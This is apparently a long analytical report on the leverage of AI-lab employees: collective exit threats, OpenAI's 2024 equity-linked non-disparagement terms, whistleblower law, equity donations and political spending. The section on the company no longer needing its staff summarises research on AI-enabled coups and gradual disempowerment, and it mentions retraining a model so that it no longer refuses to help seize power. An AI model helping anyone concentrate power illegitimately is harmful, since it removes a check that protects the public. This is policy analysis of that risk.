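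Investors who can vote the guardians out have less need of a staff revolt, but their tools are weaker at OpenAI. Holders of two thirds of the votes outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation can refill the seats immediately. Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company created its new share classes, a supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust. Fried and Reiter call this the "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that the guardians would probably back off if investors objected strongly, but conceded that nobody has tested this.

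### The same conditions in late 2026

Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023 and 5,300 when it listed. (Fore's August article gives "more than 2,500", which was probably out of date.) The tipping point is a fraction of staff, so growth doesn't change it, but organisers have to reach many more people. Matching the two thirds who had signed OpenAI's letter when it became public would take about 3,500 people at Anthropic, most of whom have never met. An online form can collect signatures at any scale, and posts on X still travel in minutes, but trust between colleagues doesn't grow as easily. OpenAI's most senior executives also backed its letter, whereas a letter against management would have to spread without help from senior executives.

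Growth also changes the mix of staff. Of the more than 500 jobs Anthropic was advertising in August, about 90 were in sales, 47 in security and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. A board could replace many of the newer employees, at some cost. The people it can't replace are a smaller part of the workforce than in 2023, and a threat to quit from a few hundred of them might now put more pressure on a board than one from several thousand other employees.

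Pay has risen mostly through stock. Anthropic offers staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. That is not far above OpenAI's base salaries in 2023, which reportedly started at about $300,000. A typical OpenAI equity package was then worth about $500,000 a year. In 2025 the company's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, the Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year. Rivals offered certain people far more. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that such sums were for a handful of senior roles.

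Offers like these make it easier for a star researcher to quit on their own. They may make a joint threat harder to organize, because the people whose support would matter most can get what they want without it. A board could also split the group by paying its most valuable members to stay.

A promise to hire everyone, like Microsoft's, would cost far more today. Matching the packages of 770 OpenAI employees, worth roughly $6 million each at the higher valuation of November 2023, would have cost about $4.6 billion. A company that wanted all of Anthropic's staff would have to replace their unvested awards. Nobody has published the value of those awards, but if it were half of the $232 billion, replacing them would cost $116 billion, nearly as much as the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand before it listed. The new employer would also need enough computing power, because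 departing staff could not take Anthropic's with them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Very few companies could make such an offer, but two of them, Amazon and Google, already own large stakes in Anthropic. They supply much of its computing power, run their own AI laboratories and have no general vote, so their position is close to Microsoft's in 2023. A partial offer would also lower the tipping point, though by less.

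Listing has mixed effects. Once the lock-up ends, Anthropic employees who leave in anger no longer need management's goodwill to sell their vested shares, so they lose less money by leaving. No single investor can hold up everyone's payout until a dispute ends, as Thrive reportedly did at OpenAI. That could happen again at OpenAI, which is still private. But the shared stake shrinks as staff sell. Someone who has sold most of their shares has less reason to sign a letter to protect the share price, and loses less if a letter lowers it. Most of the stock is still locked up, so this change has barely begun.

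A visible share price puts pressure on both the board and the signers, whom insider-trading law generally bars from selling before a letter comes out. On the day of the listing, The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. People who leave quietly, one by one, make no demand of the board, and they leave fewer people to sign a future letter.

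### If the company no longer needs its staff

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, is the core of the company's business plan, and that it will lose to rivals if it can't do this. A threat to quit gives staff power mainly because the board can't do without them, and closing the loop would make the board less dependent on them.

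*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions need human work. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Once AI can do the work, strikers lose their leverage. Soldiers and police limit what a government can do, because they may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it, but automated forces would remove that limit. The paper compares the result with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their taxpayers and tend to give them less say.

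In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to deliberate seizures of power. Seizing a country used to require the cooperation of many people, but a leader with enough capable and obedient AI systems might need almost nobody. Davidson and his colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies, among others.

Suppose AI does so much of the work at the invented company that a stayer loses $1 million, not $3 million, if everyone else leaves. Without a job offer, the tipping point rises from 50 to 100 percent, so departures would never set off more departures. The directors could also keep the business running with the few people who remained. That would have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, but it helps whoever controls the models and the computers, who in an ordinary year is the chief executive.

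Staff can lose leverage well before AI can do their whole job. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (2023) describes how workplace AI that absorbs employees' knowledge can lower the value of their expertise. Workers may not know what the system collects about them or how their employer uses it, which gives the employer a further advantage in negotiations. At an AI lab, employees' knowledge includes how to fix a failed training run, which is much of what makes an experienced researcher hard to replace.

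These arguments face several objections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation does not by itself show a permanent loss of human influence, because the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. The point is about humanity as a whole, but it also applies to a company. Staff who can no longer threaten to leave could still have votes or legal protections, and legislators could give them more.

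Partial automation may strengthen the employees who remain. If 100 researchers direct AI agents that do the work of 5,000 employees, those 100 can quickly agree on a demand, and the board would struggle to find substitutes who understand the system. The labs look closer to this stage than to full automation, so the bargaining power of top researchers may rise before it falls, while most other employees lose theirs. People who leave can also use AI agents, which now let a small team build software that once took a large one, but they can't take the lab's best models with them.

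AI systems might also refuse to take part. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", and that it wants Claude to act as a similar check by refusing to help. Anthropic writes the constitution and trains Claude, so its management could in principle train Claude not to refuse. For now, management would need researchers to do this, and they could decline or tell the public.

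## How vested equity was used to silence people who left

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it risked losing shares they had already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the terms public on 17 May. Five days later, a second Vox article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, showed how OpenAI had pressed people to accept the terms.

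### What departing staff had to sign

Since at least 2017, OpenAI has asked departing employees never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The earliest agreements cannot have put profit participation units (PPUs) at risk, because those did not exist before 2019. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from that year.

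OpenAI sent departing employees a termination letter that gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, and employers often offer severance money in exchange. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, which forbade the signer to criticise the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that this ruled out even criticism based on public facts. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would stop a former researcher from leaking a safety test, but this clause would also have stopped them from calling a published safety report unconvincing.

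A signer broke the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee had no criticisms or had promised not to voice them. People thinking of leaving could not ask former employees what to expect.

OpenAI also rushed people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days, although the equity rule allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives refused. When a second asked for two more weeks, they replied that not signing "could impact your equity". California law requires employers to give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about this kind of separation agreement. Seven days usually include five business days, so the deadline may have been legal. It was still very short for a lifelong contract with millions of dollars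 at stake, and most people signed.

Signing also carried a financial risk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that signers became personally liable, without limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $86 billion, a 0.1% fall would have been a loss of $86 million. A court might never have awarded that much, but few former employees could afford the risk.

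### Cancelling units, or making them impossible to sell

Staff held their units through a holding company, whose founding documents gave OpenAI broad powers over them:

- Former employees who did not sign the release within 60 days lost their vested units.
- OpenAI could reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".
- It had the same discretion over who could take part in tender offers.
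- It could buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value".

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that the buyback power worried staff because they had to tell the tax authorities that each grant was worth $0. Some asked whether OpenAI could now take the units back for nothing. That fear was probably exaggerated, because a new claim on future profits is commonly treated as worthless for tax on the day a company grants it, and this doesn't fix its value years later. But the units had no market price, so a former employee who disagreed with OpenAI's valuation might have had to sue.

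One former employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and sent new documents. Under the new terms, a former employee who did not sign would keep the units but would not be eligible for future tender offers or any other sale OpenAI arranged.

For someone who needed the money, the new threat of exclusion from sales was almost as bad as the old threat of cancellation, because staff could turn their units into cash only in sales that OpenAI arranged. A person shut out of those sales might have $2 million on paper and no way to spend it. Exclusion was milder than cancellation in that the holder would still gain if the company listed. With hindsight that chance was valuable, since OpenAI's valuation has risen about tenfold, but in the spring of 2024 no listing was in sight.

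Excluding people from share sales was also easier for OpenAI to defend than cancelling their units. Cancellation takes away something the holder already owns, which gives a court a clear loss to measure. A holder who is left out of a sale still has the same units, and private companies have wide freedom to choose who sells. OpenAI could also truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

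Both threats could work without being carried out. Suppose a departing employee with $2 million of units thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the company would follow through. The expected loss from refusing to sign is $200,000, but the employee could lose the whole $2 million, which may be most of what their family owns. Many people would sign even if they thought the company was probably bluffing.

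### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He risked losing his vested equity by refusing to sign the non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million. He said at the time that it was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

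Kokotajlo expected to lose that money and had no particular reason to think press coverage would save it. Because he had not signed, he could talk about the choice he had faced, which colleagues who had signed could not safely do.

He kept his units because, within a week of the first Vox article, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. His refusal is still good evidence of how strong the pressure was. Other people at OpenAI shared his worries about safety, but he is one of very few known to have turned the agreement down while OpenAI was still threatening to cancel units.

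### What Altman said, and what he had signed

Altman responded on 18 May, the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he was "genuinely embarrassed". He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and added that the company was already changing the paperwork.

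The documents cast doubt on this. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, which contained the 60-day rule and the power to reduce a dismissed employee's units to zero. All three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

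Gizmodo read the papers as suggesting that Altman knew about the clause. His signature shows that he approved the rule, but not that he read it, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. It does rule out the possibility that lower-level staff added the clause to the exit papers on their own. Vox asked OpenAI how documents Altman signed could contain the clauses without his knowing, and the company did not answer directly.

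Kwon told staff that "the team" had noticed the provision about a month earlier. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew about it in April, but former employees did not hear that their equity was safe until after the press had reported the threat.

The claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity back has held up better. The company told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell it for $0, and no former employee is known to have disproved this. But most people who left signed, so OpenAI rarely had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

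### Six days from exposure to retreat

The agreements angered current staff as well as people who had left. On 22 May Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about them at the company's weekly meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). One employee who resigned soon afterwards tagged Altman in a large internal chat channel and wrote, "my trust in them has been completely broken".

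On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message. OpenAI also released the former employees from their non-disparagement clauses and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

The company made an exception for mutual clauses, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. Companies usually agree to these in negotiated departures, often with senior people. The exception may therefore have left some of the people who knew the most still bound.

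OpenAI's staff had no formal vote on any of this and sent no mass letter threatening the board. Current employees may still have had considerable influence, because all of them would eventually leave and most held units. Concern for their equity, which had led them to side with management in November 2023, now led them to side with the company's critics. But the press coverage came first, and it is impossible to know how much OpenAI would have conceded if only its staff had complained.

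### How former staff fared in share sales

The May promises did not cover tender offers. Late that month, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from sales or force them to sell. He had received no reply when CNBC reported on his questions in June. By then OpenAI had circulated a document describing how earlier sales had worked, with sellers sorted into three groups: current staff, former staff, and former staff who worked for competitors.

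OpenAI changed the rules within two weeks of that report, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| | Earlier sales | Policy from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that each person could sell | $10m for current staff and $2m for former staff, in at least two sales | The same limit for both |
| When former staff could sell | Typically months after current staff | In the same annual sales |
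| Former staff at competitors | Separate deals with OpenAI or buyers it had approved | The same terms as other former staff |
| Forced buyback at fair market value | Allowed at any time | OpenAI will not enforce it |

OpenAI had said that the old system's separate sale for former staff saved current staff from having to wait, and let the company see how much current staff wanted to sell before it set terms for anyone else. It had also said that separate deals for people at competitors protected secrets, because the law requires a company to give certain information to all sellers in a tender offer. In past sales, that information had included details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft.

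The worry about secrets is a fair reason to keep a rival's employees out of the main sale, but it doesn't explain the lower limit for everyone else who had left. OpenAI's spokesperson stressed that all eligible sellers had received the same price, but someone with $10 million of units who had moved to a university could sell only a fifth of them, while a colleague who stayed could sell them all.

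Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that many private companies keep similar discretion over resale. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI was unusual in using its discretion over resale, along with the threat of cancellation, to keep former employees silent for life.

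Current staff still come first if holders want to sell more than investors want to buy. For example, if buyers have $1 billion to spend and current staff sell $900 million of shares, former staff who offer $400 million can sell only a quarter of it. The new policy also did not mention "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give vested units to charity and claim the tax benefit, so former staff had no guarantee of a place in them.

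The company applied the looser rules that winter, when SoftBank bought staff shares. Fortune (2024) noted that even Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

### Would a court have enforced the agreements?

No court ruled on whether the clause was enforceable, because OpenAI released most signers before anyone challenged it. Lawyers had several reasons to doubt that a court would enforce it.

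American contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something for it. Employees leaving OpenAI promised lifelong silence in return for keeping vested units they had already earned. An employer that withholds last month's salary until an employee promises never to criticise the company is likewise offering only what it already owes, and courts usually do not count that as giving something.

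OpenAI could have answered that the units had always come with a condition, because the holding company's documents required leavers to sign a general release to keep them. This is the company's best argument, but lawyers normally use "general release" to mean a promise not to sue. An employee who read the phrase on joining would not have guessed that it included a lifelong ban on criticism. A court could therefore have decided that leavers owed OpenAI only an ordinary release.

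The answer might differ from person to person. People who received extra severance pay for signing, or whose clause was mutual, did get something new in return. California also forbids employers to make people sign away claims in order to receive wages they are owed, but it is unclear whether profit units count as wages. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, ruled that merely offering a severance agreement with a broad non-disparagement clause can be illegal, though this protection does not cover supervisors.

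Lawyers who spoke to CNBC thought the worse treatment of former employees who worked at competitors might amount to an illegal penalty for changing jobs. One of them pointed to a federal ban on non-compete agreements that was due to take effect in September 2024, but a court struck it down that August. California has a much older rule against such agreements.

Whistleblower law helped less than contract law. The main California statute protects employees who report violations of the law to the government or inside their company. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the statute's largest gap is that it doesn't cover serious dangers that break no law. It also doesn't cover public criticism. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to tell the public that OpenAI was being reckless, and no whistleblower statute clearly gave him that freedom.

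A clause that would fail in court can still keep people quiet. Bullock and Arnold think attempts to enforce agreements like OpenAI's against real whistleblowers might well fail, but the threat of a lawsuit still deters people. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know the terms are unenforceable.

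### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

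The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. A company breaks the rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement and nobody stays silent, so the rule avoids the main weakness of the arguments about enforceability. It also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in such rewards, paid to at least 444 people since 2012.

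But the rule only covers reports about securities law. An employee could use it to tell the SEC that OpenAI had misled investors about a model's safety, but not to report only that the model was dangerous. The penalties are also small for a company of OpenAI's size. The largest that Sayidali and colleagues mention is $18 million, in a case about J.P. Morgan's agreements with its clients. The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI after the complaint.

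### California's law

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a safety law for the most capable AI models. It bars the companies that build these models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, or using contracts to prevent such reports. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Any employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards.

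LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the California law. To count as catastrophic, a danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also come from one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. The law does not protect contractors, although they do much of the safety testing. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is about half a percent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. An employee who sues can win more than the maximum fine.

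The large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and tell their boards every quarter what staff have reported. That may be the most useful part of the law, since it lets employees warn directors without giving their names. The public may never hear of such warnings, because the California Legislature exempted covered employees' whistleblower reports from the state's public records law.

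Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold imagined a company that discovers its new model can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, releases it with weak safeguards, and misrepresents the test results in public. In 2025 an employee who reported this to the government might have had no protection. SB 53 would help if the false statements concerned a catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own safety rules. But the damage would be far below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, so the employee would still need a lawyer to work out whether reporting was safe.

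### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to the National Whistleblower Center, it would cover former employees and independent contractors, who could go to federal regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress. No contract could waive these rights.

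The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take over the majority, and one industry group hopes the Democrats will give more attention to consumer protection (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

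Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but doubt that it clearly covers threats to equity, because a court might decide that the value of shares in a private company is too speculative to count as a loss. They propose adding a sentence that explicitly makes taking back equity a form of illegal retaliation. This would cover OpenAI's first threat, but not obviously its second, because a company that keeps someone out of a tender offer takes nothing back. To cover both, lawmakers would have to name exclusion from sales as well.

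They also open their article with Kokotajlo, although the bill would have done little for him. He wanted to warn the public, and Bullock and Arnold explain that the bill protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not statements to the press or watchdog groups. To help him, a law would have to ban the non-disparagement clause itself.

The gap mattered again in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock says he knows of no law that protects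 disclosures to private groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He has a point, because a company's secrets would be hard to protect if staff could pass them to any organisation they chose. But OpenAI's promises in 2024 covered only vested equity, so dismissal can still cost an employee a lot of money in unvested shares.

### What the contracts say now

OpenAI says its standard exit papers no longer contain a non-disparagement clause. It also promised to rewrite its equity documents, and the October 2025 restructuring replaced PPUs with ordinary stock. Outsiders cannot easily check the new terms while the company is private, so former employees depend largely on its word. If OpenAI goes public, it will normally have to publish its standard share award agreements. Bullock and Arnold note that the 2024 promises did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose the earlier terms.

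Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses too. In mid-2024 an online post alleged, citing private information, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. In July, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He acknowledged that this conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June. He added that it would not enforce old clauses against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

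That practice was much milder than OpenAI's, because someone who turned down severance gave up extra money rather than pay they had already earned. But the secrecy meant that, as with OpenAI, outsiders could not know which former employees had agreed to keep quiet. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause. A clause could still forbid criticism on other subjects.

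Google DeepMind has been slower to drop the non-disparagement clause in its employment contracts. The clause continued to apply after people left, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a Washington Post report from November 2026. Staff have petitioned managers to remove it. Google has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts and told the Post that it does not plan to enforce it against former employees, but it has not changed the older contracts. Many DeepMind staff work in London, where British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning about danger to health or safety.

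Former DeepMind staff can sell their vested stock without a tender offer, but they could still fear a lawsuit. One DeepMind employee told the Post that "if it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people".

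## What cashing out lets staff do

A company can threaten an employee's unsold shares, but it can't take back the money from a completed sale. Cashing out may therefore make staff independent enough to resign, criticise the company and pay for causes that management dislikes.

Cashing out may instead weaken staff as a check on management. People who have sold most of their shares have less reason to care what the company does, and those who disagree with it most may use the money to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the members who care most about an organisation's decline often go first, and it loses its strongest critics.

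Suppose a critical letter will spread only once it has 15 signatures, and ten employees are ready to sign. If four of the ten sell their shares and leave, the organisers need nine more signatures instead of five. The four who left can talk more freely to journalists and lawmakers, so cashing out can increase outside pressure on the company while reducing pressure from staff.

### Leaving and speaking out after a sale

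There is little evidence on whether staff leave after cashing out. OpenAI has not published how many of the roughly 600 people who sold shares in October 2025 have since left. Even many resignations would be hard to interpret, because people who already plan to leave have the most reason to sell. It is too early to tell at Anthropic, because its shares had traded for little more than two weeks by early December 2026 and most staff stock was still locked up.

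Share sales can also give staff a reason to stay. Wilson says they ease the pressure on companies to retain staff who can't otherwise sell. But cash makes it easier to leave and give up unvested shares, and nobody has measured which effect is larger at an AI company.

Research on other technology companies partly supports the first prediction. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared American companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that went public, though those companies also attracted new inventors. Cash may be only part of the reason inventors left, since going public also changes how managers run research.

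Employees who leave to start AI companies do not seem to need money from selling their shares. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and both raised billions of dollars from outside investors. Sutskever still had about $7 billion of OpenAI equity two years after leaving. Having their own money may still have made it easier for both to risk starting a company.

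The best-known testimony about how money affects speaking out concerns unsold shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected to lose his vested equity, so he did not need cash to speak. Many other departing employees signed, and some of them might have refused if they had already had a few million dollars in the bank.

### How staff shares reach charities

Staff have a clearer record of giving money away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Early hires could reportedly pledge up to half of their grant. Newer hires can have up to a quarter of theirs matched.

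Many of these gifts go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a charity. The employee transfers shares to the charity, takes any tax deduction straight away, and later recommends which organisations should receive the money. The charity then legally owns the shares, so the employee can't take them back. No law requires the account to pay out a minimum each year. Money in the account can pay for AI safety research or policy analysis, but not for an election campaign.

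The tax rules and the match give employees a strong incentive to donate shares. An employee in California who sells $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing, after owning them for more than a year, owes about $371,000 in tax and keeps $629,000. If the employee instead gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund can sell them tax-free and has the full $1 million. A three-for-one match raises this to $4 million. The employee gives up $629,000 of spendable money to direct more than six times as much to charity, before counting the tax deduction.

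Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because Anthropic issues the extra shares. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that the company's figures for prospective investors included the donations as a non-cash expense. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the matching shares are Class N stock, so the charities that hold them generally have no vote.

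Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 shares for each one pledged, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must have come from the company's earlier hires, who are on the three-for-one terms. The table restates these amounts at the $83 offer price and adds two other sources of money that press reports often mention with them.

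| Source | Who decides where it goes | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledged shares | About half the staff, individually | $20bn | Irrevocable once a fund owns the shares |
| Company match | Presumably the same employees | $46bn | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The company | $70bn | Shares already in a subsidiary Anthropic owns |
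| Co-founders' pledges | Seven people | $112bn | Voluntary and revocable |

The employees' own $20 billion equals a little under a tenth of the $232 billion staff held at the listing. It is still an enormous sum for charities, but most staff wealth remains available for other purposes.

Charities will have to wait for much of the money. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Before the listing, a fund that accepted shares had no market on which to sell them. Manifold Markets, a forecasting company, proposed a swap to get round this. In its example, an employee gives $25,000 of Anthropic stock to a charity platform, and Anthropic's match brings the total to $100,000. Another donor on the platform swaps $100,000 in cash for the stock. The employee can then fund an AI safety programme immediately, while the other donor waits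 for a listing and gives the proceeds away later. The example assumed a listing in 2028, after the share price had risen fivefold. Anthropic listed two years earlier, at about 25 times the valuation in the example, though the price per share rose by less because the company had issued new shares.

OpenAI staff had to wait for management to let them donate their equity. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reported that the company opened a donation round to current and former staff about 18 months later than it had promised, and gave them little time to take part. OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity as a selling point in recruitment. Someone who received a six-figure grant in 2019 could have millions of dollars to donate.

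### The co-founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. At the time, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) calculates from the last private share price that the pledge was worth about $79 billion by October. The listing raised that to $112 billion, more than five times what about 2,600 employees had pledged.

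The founders' promise is also much weaker than a completed staff gift. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Their lock-up is longer than the staff's, lasting up to a year, though some shares are released after about six months. The founders would keep their say over the Class F share even if they fulfilled the pledge.

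### Charities and the share price

All four sources of money depend on Anthropic's share price. TechCrunch valued the staff pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund at a total of $156 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. Three trading days after the listing, at $87.64 a share, the total was about $144 billion. Each one-dollar fall in the share price reduces it by roughly $1.6 billion. Anthropic's board may also add another 2 percent of the company to the Public Benefit Fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. TechCrunch reported that the rise is measured from the offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

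Charities that expect donations of Anthropic stock have a reason to want the company to prosper, which creates a conflict of interest for those that are supposed to criticise it. Suppose an AI safety group is waiting for $5 million of the stock and finds a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models. If publishing the result made the price drop by 10 percent, the donation would be worth $500,000 less. The group might publish anyway, but its fundraisers would have a reason to object. The donors have a similar conflict. An employee who plans to fund malaria nets wants a high share price as much as one who plans to spend the money on themselves, and may feel better about wanting it.

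A charity can protect the gifts it has received by selling shares as soon as it is allowed to and putting the money elsewhere, but this doesn't protect the gifts it still hopes to get. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists (people who try to give where the money does the most good) had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. One of the movement's largest backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years for fraud.

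Staff will probably also fund some critics of the AI industry more readily than others. A researcher who chose to work at Anthropic may gladly pay for safety research or campaigns for stricter testing. Groups that want companies to stop building frontier models altogether will likely have more trouble finding donors there.

### Personal and company money in the 2026 elections

Donors who want to influence elections can give to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. The largest one focused on AI, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with $100 million and the backing of Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). It supports candidates from both parties who favour lighter regulation of AI.

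Fearn (2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each, for a total of $25 million, half of what they had promised to the wider effort. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an analysis for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) put the couple's total gifts to Leading the Future and the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc. at $50 million, which leaves about $25 million for MAGA Inc.

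Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to an opponent of Leading the Future, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers and unions launched in June with $5 million to support stricter AI safety rules (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). One focus of the contest was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $6 million against him through another committee, while Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000 to support him.

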